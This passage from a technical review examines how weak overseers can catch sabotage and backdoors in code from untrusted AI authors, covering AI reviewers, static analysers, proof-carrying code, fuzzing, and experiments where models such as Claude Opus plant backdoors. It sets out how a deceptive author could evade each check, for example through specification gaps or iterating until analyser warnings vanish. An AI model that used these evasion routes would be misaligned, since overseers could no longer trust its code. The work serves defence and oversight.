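Without a false-alarm rate, we can't easily tell whether a better score reflects more skill or just more reporting. Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses designed for security work. Anthropic's harness raised Opus's detection rate from 74% to 82% on the changes it completed, but also raised the number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4. OpenAI's harness lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8 percentage points and produced fewer findings. We would expect both results if the harnesses had only changed how readily the models reported problems. Anthropic's harness did find six flaws that every model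 had missed without it, but each appeared in a report with at least 14 findings, and a weak overseer would have had to work out which one mattered.

In a smaller experiment, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, showed models 64 functions with a memory flaw and the repaired version of each. GPT-5.6 sol wrongly flagged 38% of the repaired functions. Its overall accuracy was 59%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, which implies that it caught about 56% of the flawed functions. The models saw excerpts and could not search the repository, so an agent that can search it may do better.

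### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

An overseer needs to know whether to block a change and what is wrong with it. Chen, Wang and colleagues measure these separately in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026). Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, has 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless ones that contain complete security fixes. For each vulnerable request, they wrote down the flaw and the code that proves it before grading any reviews. The *verdict* score records whether the reviewer blocked the request. The *identification* score records whether the reviewer described the actual flaw, including the condition the code violates and the possible consequences. The *evidence* score records whether the reviewer also pointed to the code that proves the flaw is real. A block counts as fully justified only if the review passes on all three.

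Chen, Wang and colleagues compared CodeRabbit's commercial reviewer with PRGuard, a reviewer they built themselves. In PRGuard, ordinary programs collect code related to the change, a model proposes possible flaws, and a separate call to the model tests each possible flaw against the repository. PRGuard blocks the change only if a flaw survives that test.

The table shows the results for the 31 vulnerable requests that both reviewers examined. The missing-guard cases, where the code lacks a security check it should contain, overlap with the last two rows. I calculated CodeRabbit's figures for the project histories by subtraction.

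| Cases | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 16 |
| 14 with a missing guard | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 19 from project histories | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 12 that PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

PRGuard and CodeRabbit blocked almost equally often, but PRGuard identified 1.38 times as many of the flaws, and three times as many of those where a guard was missing. Its whole advantage comes from 12 flaws that PRGuard itself had discovered earlier, running on a different model. Of the other 19 flaws, each reviewer identified 12. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer. It is much better evidence that counting blocks can mislead, because six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks on the flaws PRGuard had discovered were for some other problem.

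One of those six changes let users resume a paused task on an automation platform by sending its identifier. The code checked that the user had access to a project, but not that the task belonged to that project, so a user could resume another project's task and read its contents. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of the way the code displayed a secret on the user's screen. An author given this review would fix the display, resubmit, and leave the access flaw in place.

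When the author resubmits the code, the reviewer might notice the real flaw, or it might approve the change because the author fixed what it complained about. A weak overseer would struggle to correct the reviewer, because a plausible but wrong diagnosis looks much like a correct one. A deceiver also learns from the review that the planted defect went unnoticed. So when authors can revise and resubmit, as they normally can, the identification score predicts the catch rate better than the verdict does.

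Mistaken explanations are common in simpler settings too. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models on real vulnerable code and its repaired versions, and found that 30% of the correct verdicts came with the wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and called the faulty line good practice.

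### Reversed and partial fixes

Most of the MalPR-Bench cases began as security fixes. In 37, the researchers reversed part of a real fix. In seven, they kept most of a fix but left out one security check. Another 33 recreate incomplete fixes by a project's developers, and 14 of those served only to develop PRGuard. Chen, Wang and colleagues call all 89 requests malicious because a reviewer should not trust the author, but nobody designed these flaws to get past a reviewer, so for our purposes they are closer to accidental defects than to planted ones.

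The method also affects how hard the flaws are to see. When someone reverses a fix, the diff shows a security check being deleted, which is easy to notice. PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37 reversed fixes with either model tested, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4-pro. It identified only three of the seven flaws in the partial fixes. An average over both groups mostly reflects the easier reversed fixes, so an overseer should not treat it as the catch rate for sabotage.

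Unlike SecPRBench, MalPR-Bench measures false alarms. With DeepSeek, PRGuard blocked four of the 50 harmless requests (8%), and with GPT-5.5 it blocked five (10%). These rates would be too high if a person had to check every block, because nearly all the blocks would be false alarms when sabotage is rare. But all 50 requests are security fixes, so the rate on ordinary changes could be quite different.

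### Why missing code is harder to see

A deleted check appears in the diff as a removed line, but if the author never wrote the check, no line shows the problem, and the reviewer has to know that the check should exist. Honest authors often leave things out, as they did in most of the defective patches that Guo and colleagues examined.

Language models have trouble noticing omissions even in plain text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did well at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on omissions. One proposed explanation is that a model works by attending to pieces of text, and a gap leaves nothing to attend to.

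Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered a fact. They measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, depending on the design of the check, and 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the question and taking votes did not make the models useful at detecting omissions.

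A model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaced a vague question about what was missing with a series of specific ones. It caught 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 6%. That catch rate is still low, and these omissions were not chosen to evade the checker.

A code reviewer has no transcript from which to make such a list. The reviewer can use a specification instead, but it often isn't detailed enough. The other source is existing code that does a similar job. If every other function that returns a customer's order first checks who is asking, a new function without that check stands out.

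### What the surrounding code adds

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested PRGuard on 12 changes with missing guards. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 blocked one change, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With the full system, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five. The full system provides surrounding code, but it also reviews in stages and consults a collection of known flaw patterns, so the improvement can't be attributed to the surrounding code alone.

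On the 19 changes from project histories, the extra material mainly helped the models give evidence for flaws they could already name without it. The number of reviews with adequate evidence rose from 6 to 12 for GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 10 for DeepSeek, while the number that named the flaw rose only from 13 to 14 and from 10 to 12. The added evidence is useful to a weak overseer, who can check a cited line of code more easily than a bare claim.

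Giving AI reviewers more code does not always help them. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, had eight models review pull requests and compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers. Given the diff and a short summary, the models raised between 15% and 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added a fixed selection of surrounding material, which lengthened the input by only about a quarter at most. The models could not choose what to read, and the benchmark covers general review comments, with almost no security fixes. *AACR-Bench (2026)* likewise identifies irrelevant code from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of incorrect comments.

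Agents that search the code themselves avoid some of this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model with access to the repository and the ability to run code caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, than the same model given only the diff. They did not separate the benefit of reading more code from the benefit of running it.

Even with access to the whole repository, an AI reviewer can miss a flaw. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent free access to the repository for seven vulnerable changes and ran it twice on each. For four of the changes, the proof of the flaw lay elsewhere in the files that the change touched, and the agent named three of those four flaws. For the other three, the proof lay in code that did a similar job but had no direct connection to the change. In the six runs on those three changes, the agent blocked the change four times but never named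 the flaw. It could have opened the relevant file, but following calls from the changed code would not have singled that file out. An overseer may therefore get better reviews from the same agent by asking it to find other code that does the same job and list the checks that code makes.

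## Analysing code without running it

A *static analyser* is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to all the code it can read, without running it. An AI reviewer, by contrast, chooses which files to open and can overlook the one that matters. The analyser also treats every change the same way, however many it has checked, and the author's description of a change cannot influence it. However, a deceiver can usually find out the rules, and can often run the same analyser before submitting anything.

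### How an analyser follows values

The five lines below seat guests at tables for ten and print the average number of guests per table. The symbol `//` means "divide and round down".

```
1  guests = read_integer()
2  tables = 0
3  if guests >= 10:
4      tables = guests // 10
5  print(guests / tables)
```

An analyser calculates the range of values that each variable could hold at each point in this program, whereas a test would run it with one particular number of guests.

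| Point in the program | `guests` | `tables` |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | any whole number | 0 |
| After line 3, if the condition holds | 10 or more | 0 |
| After line 4 | 10 or more | 1 or more |
| Before line 5, by either route | any whole number | 0 or more |

Line 5 divides by `tables`, whose range includes 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero. The warning is correct, because the program crashes if seven guests come.

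If the author fixes this by running line 5 only when there are at least ten guests, the division is safe, but a simple analyser still warns about it. When it merged the two routes, it kept one range for each variable and did not record that `tables` is at least 1 whenever `guests` is at least 10. A more precise analyser would keep the routes separate, but each additional `if` can double their number, so any analyser has to merge some of them on a large program.

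### Why no analyser is perfect

An analyser is *sound* for a property, such as "never divides by zero", if it warns about every program that can violate the property. It is *complete* if it warns only about programs that can violate it. So if a sound analyser gives no warning, the program cannot violate the property, and if a complete analyser gives a warning, the program can. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that warns about every program is sound and one that never warns is complete.

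Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever divides by zero. We could take any program that contains no division and add a line at the end that divides by zero. The new program would divide by zero exactly when the original finishes, so we could use the tool to find out whether the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, and the same is true for programs without division. The same argument applies to a tool that checks whether a program ever sends a password to a stranger.

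The theorem doesn't prevent an analyser from being right about a particular program, or about every program in a restricted language. For unrestricted code, designers have to accept false alarms, misses, or cases where the analyser gives no answer. The most widely used security analysers have some of each.

Soundness matters most when dismissing a warning, because one execution is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means claiming that no execution can trigger it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system in which a language model gathers the relevant code and builds a small environment for it, and a sound analyser then decides whether the error is possible. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs, EVIDENT removed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 bugs. When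 language models made the final decision themselves, every model dismissed some real bugs. EVIDENT's analyser could still wrongly dismiss a warning if the environment built by the model left out a way the driver can be called.

### What current analysers catch

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested three widely used analysers on 20,000 versions of real C and C++ programs, half with a known vulnerability and half with the repair. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, Infer summarises what each function does to memory, and Semgrep mostly looks for patterns in the text of the code. They counted a version as flagged if the analyser raised at least one relevant warning in the files that the repair changed.

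| Analyser | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

For six of the seven configurations, a warning is almost no evidence of whether the known flaw is present. CodeQL's catch rate nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but so did its false-alarm rate, so the newer version only warns more often. Infer's 2024 release did somewhat better than chance, but its 2026 release did not.

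Most warnings seem to concern something other than the flaw. In one version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow. The repair fixed a different problem and didn't change that line, so CodeQL gave the same warning about the repaired version. Tang and colleagues also inspected warnings from the cases where an analyser's score had dropped most sharply over time. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings pointed to a line that the repair had changed.

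This test is demanding because the two versions of a program are nearly identical, and a warning about the repaired version may point to a different real bug. An analyser may do better at telling a vulnerable change from an ordinary one.

An overseer should also check that the analysis took place. In 79% of Semgrep's cases, the output recorded a parsing problem or a timeout, yet every run reported success. A file that the analyser couldn't parse is unchecked, even if the summary shows no warnings for it.

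Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested five analysers on individual code changes instead of whole versions. All 815 changes had contributed to real vulnerabilities. The best single tool, Flawfinder, put a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, and the five together did so for 78%. But of the 400 warnings the researchers checked by hand, only 7% described the vulnerability and pointed to the right line, while 76% were unrelated to it. Many of the apparent catches were therefore probably coincidences.

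### Planted defects outside the rules

Both studies take their flaws from public vulnerability records, and neither treats them as deliberate, so these rates describe accidental defects. A deceiver would choose one of the many kinds of flaw that the rules handle badly. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 security analysers and found that most focus on a limited set of weaknesses.

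Charoenwet and colleagues found that coverage varied widely by type of flaw. Flawfinder gave a warning of the right general type for 46% of the changes that mishandled memory or other resources. The five tools together gave only one such warning across the 38 changes with faulty access control, and none for the 13 changes where a protection such as encryption or certificate checking failed. The worst-case catch rate is therefore close to zero.

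Access control flaws are difficult for a general-purpose analyser to find because nothing in the code looks wrong. The automation platform that let users resume other people's tasks read a record from a database, as many correct programs do. To catch the flaw, an analyser would need a rule that users can only access tasks in their own projects. The flaw involving negative holiday days is similar, because subtracting a negative number is ordinary arithmetic and is wrong here only under the employer's rules.

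Analysers can also miss flaws that their rules are supposed to cover. In one case, CodeQL's rules for detecting software that fails to check a server's certificate properly matched only functions from one security library, so they missed a vulnerable program that used the equivalent Windows functions.

A clean result from an analyser is less informative when the code's author can see the warnings. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports experiments in which language models wrote programs with guidance from an analyser. Four methods of guidance, each tried on three models, all significantly increased the share of working programs that passed the analyser, by 12 to 48 percentage points. Only two of the twelve combinations improved significantly on an independent security check. These models were trying to write secure code, but a deceiver who revised a change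 until the warnings stopped would have no reason to remove a flaw the analyser had missed.

### Reviewers with and without an analyser

A reviewer might still use warnings to decide where to look first. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated the effect of first reading the functions with the most warnings per line. With CodeQL's warnings, reviewers would read about 13% less harmless code before reaching the first vulnerable function. That is a modest gain, and the calculation did not involve human reviewers.

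The few experiments with people are discouraging. Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009), in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, showed industry developers a commercial analyser's warnings about real vulnerabilities. The average developer did no better than chance at recognising which warnings were security threats. Experience with such tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled it. Hartog (2015), in *Octopull*, displayed analysers' warnings inside the pull requests of a university software course and found no convincing effect on what students fixed or discussed. However, the students chose whether to install the tool, and most warnings concerned style and code quality.

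False reassurance about code harms AI reviewers more than correct information helps them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built an analyser that lists which safety checks are certain to have happened before each risky operation in a C or C++ function. They gave language models vulnerable and repaired functions with true notes about these checks, false notes or no notes. All the true notes together raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. A false note that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. A false note that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

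A weak overseer should therefore be most careful with output that declares code safe. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which notes failed, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

### Restricting the author

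An overseer can limit what the author may write instead of examining more of it. Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but the overseer can accept only code from a restricted set in which the important questions are easy to answer. This means rejecting everything else, including some harmless code.

Three kinds of restriction are common, and they replace the open question "is anything wrong here?" with a short list of narrower ones. *Types* limit the values a variable may hold. If a function declares that it returns a number between 0 and 1, a reviewer can check that claim without knowing what the rest of the program does. *Invariants* are statements that must stay true throughout, such as "scoring one answer never affects the score of another". Rules on *permitted constructs* exclude features that make code hard to follow, such as executing text as a command or changing data that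 other functions share. If a function can affect nothing except the value it returns, a reviewer can judge it in isolation.

Software has to enforce these restrictions, because a written instruction to the author works only if the author cooperates. A type checker or a *linter* (a program that checks for forbidden constructs) can automatically reject code that breaks them. Many invariants are too complicated for such tools, so a reviewer has to check those by reading the code.

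### The July 2026 backdoor experiment

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether coding restrictions help a weak reviewer. Winninger prepared two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines that evaluates language models. The versions behaved identically, but one had strict types, data that could not change after creation, and invariants written next to the code they governed. He then specified 11 backdoors, and Claude Opus 4.6 implemented them in both versions. All the backdoors passed the program's tests.

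The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a model small enough to run on a home computer. It read one function at a time and answered one question per pass, such as whether the function matched its name and description, or whether it had undeclared side effects. In half the conditions, it also received the declared types and descriptions of related code, retrieved by a small lookup program.

| Condition | Backdoors caught | Share of reports that were correct |
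|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 100% |
| Ordinary code with lookup | 9 of 11 | 100% |
| Restricted code | 9 of 11 | 89% |
| Restricted code with lookup | 10 of 11 | 96% |

One function was supposed to produce a single result per category, but it did so only if its input was already sorted, as the test data happened to be. The restricted version included the statement that the function accepts scores in any order, so the reviewer could see that the code contradicted it. The reviewer missed the problem in the ordinary version, which had the same code without that statement.

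The restrictions and the lookup program overlapped a good deal. Either one alone added three catches, but once the reviewer had the lookup program, restricting the code added only one more. The backdoor that the reviewer missed in all four conditions made the program silently skip certain records. It looked the same with and without the restrictions, so they didn't help the reviewer notice it.

Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and it used so few backdoors that different results on one or two could change the conclusion. On an earlier set of eight backdoors, with a single general question per function, the reviewer caught five in ordinary code without lookup and four in restricted code with lookup. Splitting the review into separate questions may therefore matter as much as the restrictions. The scoring also counted any report that named the right file and contained an expected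 keyword as a catch, so some catches may have been wrong diagnoses.

Because these defects were planted, the evidence is more relevant to deception than the studies of analysers. But the same backdoors went into both versions, so no one was trying to get around the restrictions. The deceiver also didn't write the invariants. A coding agent normally writes the descriptions along with the code, so it could have hidden the sorting problem by leaving out the sentence about order. An invariant from an untrusted author therefore deserves no more trust than the author's other claims.

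### Proof-carrying code

A reviewer checking invariants written in ordinary language must still understand both the invariants and the code. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, removes the need to understand the code. It has four steps.

1. The overseer states in a formal language what the code must do or must never do. This is the *specification*.
2. A program that the overseer trusts combines the specification with the submitted code and produces a mathematical statement. If the statement is true, the code meets the specification.
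3. The author supplies a proof of that statement.
4. A *proof checker* on the overseer's side confirms that each step of the proof follows from the previous ones by an accepted rule.

For the repaired seating program and the specification "never divides by zero", the statement to prove is that if the number of guests is a whole number of at least ten, dividing it by ten and rounding down does not give zero. The proof takes one line, since ten or more divided by ten is at least one. It confirms that the simple analyser's warning about this program was a false alarm.

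The overseer never has to trust the author. If the author changes the code after writing the proof, step 2 yields a different statement, and the checker rejects the proof unless it also establishes the new statement. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the overseer doesn't need a procedure that works on every program. The author has to find a proof for one program, and the overseer rejects code without a proof, even if the code is correct.

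A proof can be extremely hard to find but simple to check, as a mathematical result from October 2026 shows. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, and many other results relied on it. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

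Lean's checker applies a fixed set of logical rules, one step at a time. Although it cannot invent an algorithm for 3-SAT, it verified a refutation that human researchers had not found. The check would have worked equally well if the AI had been trying to deceive. A person who couldn't follow the proof would only have to confirm that the checker had accepted it without extra assumptions, and that the theorem said that the hypothesis is false. The second task requires some care, because if the formal definition of running time left some of the algorithm's steps uncounted, even a flawless proof would establish something much less interesting.

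### What the specification leaves out

A proof shows only that code meets its specification. The repaired seating program provably never divides by zero, but it seats 25 guests at two tables for ten because line 4 rounds down. Similarly, the faulty guard in the Django patch would have met a specification that the setting must *equal* true or false, because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

A deceiver can exploit a gap between what the specification says and what the overseer wants, without attacking the checker. Suppose a company requires proof that only logged-in customers can open an invoice. The programmer can supply a valid proof for code that lets every customer open everyone else's invoices, because the specification doesn't limit access to the customer who received the invoice. If the programmer also writes the specification, the proof gives the overseer very little protection. Research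 on restricting what AI agents can do on a computer has a similar weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest.

A specification is often much shorter than the code, so a weak overseer can read it properly. A fast sorting program may take hundreds of lines, but its specification needs only two: each item in the output is no larger than the next, and the output contains exactly the items that were in the input. The overseer can also write the specification before the author begins, and a rule such as "no customer can read another customer's invoice" can apply to every later change.

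But someone reading a short specification also has to notice what is missing from it. Without its second line, the sorting specification would accept a program that always returns an empty list, and the remaining line would still look reasonable. The experiments with medical notes showed that language models are much worse at spotting omissions than errors. The human reviewers who missed the negative holiday days also failed to think of a rule that nobody had written down. Much ordinary software has no complete specification at all.

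Some gaps in a specification are easier to close by listing what the program is allowed to do. A specification of what a registration function should store would not rule out copying the user's password to a log, but a rule that the function may write only to the accounts database would. Such a rule covers side effects the overseer never thought of, provided the formal model of the program includes them. Many specifications leave out running time, though an extra half second at login led to the discovery of the xz backdoor.

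## Running the code in a sandbox

An overseer can run a program without understanding it first. In a sandbox, the overseer chooses an input and watches what the program does, including things not in the specification, such as how long a login takes. The author's comments and summary can't change the result. If the program crashes or sends a password to a stranger, the overseer sees it happen and doesn't have to argue about what the code means. A run in which nothing bad happens is much harder to interpret.

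### What a run establishes

Running a program shows how it behaved on the inputs tried, in the environment used. The environment includes the operating system, the installed libraries, the network, the date and any data the program finds on the machine.

The seating program from the previous section crashes if fewer than ten guests come. An overseer who tries it with 30 guests sees it print 10, which is correct. *Coverage* is the share of a program that a set of runs executes, and this run covers all five lines. It still misses the crash, because with seven guests the program jumps from line 3 to line 5, and the run with 30 guests never makes that jump. Counting jumps as well as lines would have revealed the gap. But runs with 30 and 7 guests together make every jump, and neither reveals that the program gives 25 guests only two tables. Coverage is most informative when it is low, because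 the overseer then knows which lines nobody has checked.

Somebody also has to recognise a bad result. Software testers use the term *oracle* for the rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. With 25 guests, the program prints 12.5 and exits normally, so only an overseer who remembers that a table seats ten will notice the error. The simplest automatic oracle is a crash. *Sanitizers* add other oracles by inserting checks when the program is compiled, which stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a program that reads slightly past the end of a list may keep running with no visible error.

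Most overseers have to settle for *partial execution*, which means running only part of a program, or all of it on a small share of its possible inputs. For example, a payment system may need a bank's servers, which the overseer has to replace with stand-ins that return fixed answers. The result then depends on how well the stand-ins imitate the real servers.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a share *p* of all inputs exposes a flaw, and the overseer tries *N* inputs at random. Each run misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one run finds it is

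1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If one input in a hundred exposes the flaw, 300 random runs find it about 95% of the time. But if the flaw appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, out of about 4.3 billion possible values, the chance of finding it in a single run is *p* = 1/2^32. A billion runs then find the flaw only about 21% of the time, and take nearly 12 days at a thousand runs a second. A 95% chance would take about 13 billion runs, or about five months. If the field had eight bytes, the chance of finding the flaw in a billion runs would be about one in 18 billion.

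By the same formula, an overseer who sees *N* clean random runs can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*N*. This is reassuring for accidental defects if the test inputs resemble real ones, because a flaw that inputs rarely expose will harm almost nobody. It is much less reassuring for planted defects, because a small *p* makes the flaw hard for the overseer to find but doesn't stop an author who knows the right input from using it as soon as the software is released.

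### How fuzzing improves the odds

*Fuzzing* is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. Early fuzzers sent random data to Unix utilities to see if they crashed. Modern *coverage-guided* fuzzers do better by tracking which code each run reached and using that to generate later inputs.

1. The overseer supplies a few sample inputs.
2. The fuzzer makes a small random change to one of them and runs the program, recording which jumps the program makes.
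3. If the program makes a new jump, the fuzzer keeps that input.
4. The fuzzer repeats steps 2 and 3, starting from the inputs it has kept, and so works its way deeper into the program.

This doesn't by itself help with the four-byte value. The program compares all four bytes at once, so an input with three correct bytes takes the same route as one with none, and the fuzzer doesn't keep it. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how newer fuzzers get around this. One method splits the comparison into four, one for each byte. An input with the correct first byte then reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and goes on to the second byte.

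Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding all four in turn takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses on average, instead of 4.3 billion. The fuzzer also has to change the right part of the input. If the input is a thousand bytes long and the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time, it needs about a million runs, or 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second.

The improvement depends on the fuzzer getting feedback as its inputs get closer to the right value. Some checks give no feedback until the whole value is right, so the odds of passing them are no better than with random guessing. Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of their experiments because triggering it required a key that only the attacker held, so a fuzzer could not have triggered it in a reasonable time.

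### Backdoors that do not crash

Even when a fuzzer reaches a backdoor, it normally won't detect it, because a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. Kokkonis and colleagues' tool, ROSA, instead monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network.

Their example is sudo, a Unix command that lets a user run a program with someone else's privileges after entering a password. All wrong passwords should lead to the same kind of system calls, those that print an error message. If one wrong password makes sudo start the requested program instead, the overseer can tell that something is badly wrong without knowing which line of code is responsible.

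ROSA applies this idea without a description of the program. It first fuzzes the program for a minute and stores inputs that take different routes through it. It then fuzzes for hours. For each new input, it finds the stored input that took the most similar route and compares the types of system call the two inputs caused. If the types differ, it reports the new input to a person.

ROSA's developers tested it on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from router software and from attacks on open-source projects. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA wrote nearly all of the rest, and the developers searched for them without knowing how they worked. ROSA found all 17 at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. On average it took about an hour and a half, and a person had to inspect seven reports at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that searches the program for suspicious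 text without running it, found four of the 17 and left an average of 308 pieces of text to inspect.

In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor. The oracle recognised the backdoor in every run where the fuzzer did trigger it. Ten of the failures involved one router's web server, where the standard sample inputs never led to the backdoor. With sample inputs aimed at the part of the server that reads web addresses, ROSA found that backdoor in seven runs out of ten. An overseer who has some idea where to look can therefore gain a lot by choosing better sample inputs.

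### Ten minutes per change

Eight hours is too long for a project that receives many changes a day. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) adapted the method to check each change in ten minutes. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes the new version of a program and raises an alarm only if an input causes a combination of system calls that the new version does not normally make and that the old version does not make on the same input.

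They tested it on 13 programs, repeating each check 20 times because fuzzing is random. For the first and third rows of the table, they put known backdoors into *commits* (single recorded changes) and into whole releases. For the other rows, they used harmless versions of the same programs.

| Share of runs that raised an alarm | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, normal mode | 90% | 83% |
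| Harmless, normal mode | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Backdoored, normal mode, attacker prepared for Lily | 54% | 46% |
| Harmless, strict mode | 2.5% | 18% |

Lily's false-alarm rate on commits is low because it requires both conditions. It would have raised an alarm in 14% of the runs on harmless commits with only the first condition, and in 10% with only the second. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, ten of them sabotaged, Lily's rates for commits would give the overseer about nine real alarms and 20 false ones, compared with about 500 false alarms from the hypothetical reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate. Nearly a third of Lily's alarms would be real.

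Each alarm also comes with the input that caused it and the lines of code involved. Even for releases that differed by more than a million lines, the average report highlighted a dozen lines or fewer. A weak overseer can rerun the code on that input and see the suspicious behaviour, which is much easier than judging an argument about the code.

Most of those who planted these defects knew nothing about Lily. Against a simulated attacker who did (the table's third row), the catch rate falls by almost half. In a strict mode designed to resist such attackers, Lily caught about as many backdoors as before but raised many more false alarms, so Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using that mode for random audits.

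Lily can only judge code that the fuzzer reaches. Across 337 harmless commits that changed code, the fuzzer ran on average only about 32% of the lines it could in principle have run. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small programs that developers write to pass the fuzzer's inputs to their software. These often didn't run the changed code, although the newest ones ran nearly all of it. The fuzzer reached every backdoor in the experiment at least once, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about backdoors elsewhere. An overseer should check how many of the changed lines the fuzzer ran before being reassured by the absence of an alarm.

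System calls are also a poor oracle for many logic errors. A server that sends a customer someone else's invoice probably makes the same system calls as one that sends the right invoice. To catch the error, the oracle would need the rule about who may see which invoice, just as the analysers would.

### AI reviewers that run code

AI reviewers can choose their own inputs and decide what counts as a bad result. *CyberDual* reports a large contest between AI authors and AI reviewers. The AI authors planted memory errors in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, and for each error they had to supply an input that made the changed library crash. This produced 1,088 valid planted defects.

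The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol, each working as an agent that could build, run and edit the code. They were not given the author's crashing input. They were told that most changes are safe and asked to repair any exploitable defect. Afterward, a separate program ran the author's input on the reviewer's final code. The reviewer was credited with catching the defect only if the library no longer crashed, however persuasive its report was.

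Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the defects, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. These are averages, and the catch rate differed greatly between kinds of review. In some reviews, the author had written one commit for a task without seeing the project's own solution. In others, the author had seen that solution, or the reviewer had to go through a history of 50 to 199 commits.

| Material under review | Sonnet 5 missed | Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed |
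|---|---|---|---|
| One commit, author had not seen the project's solution | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One commit, author had seen the project's solution | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| History of 50 to 199 commits | 24% | 17% | 19% |

Long histories are hard to review partly because they contain so much harmless material. When Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the same defects with most of the unrelated commits hidden, it caught 90% instead of 80%. A real overseer could not filter the history this way, because it requires knowing which commits are suspect.

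The results also depend on the software. In a smaller experiment on the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 defects and GPT-6-Sol caught 85, which reverses their order. In the long histories from those engines, Sonnet 5 caught 22 of 32 and GPT-6-Sol caught 16.

### What the successful reviewers did

Reviewers who ran code caught more defects. In single commits whose author had seen the project's solution, Opus 4.8 caught 94% of the defects when it ran code and about 70% when it neither built nor ran anything.

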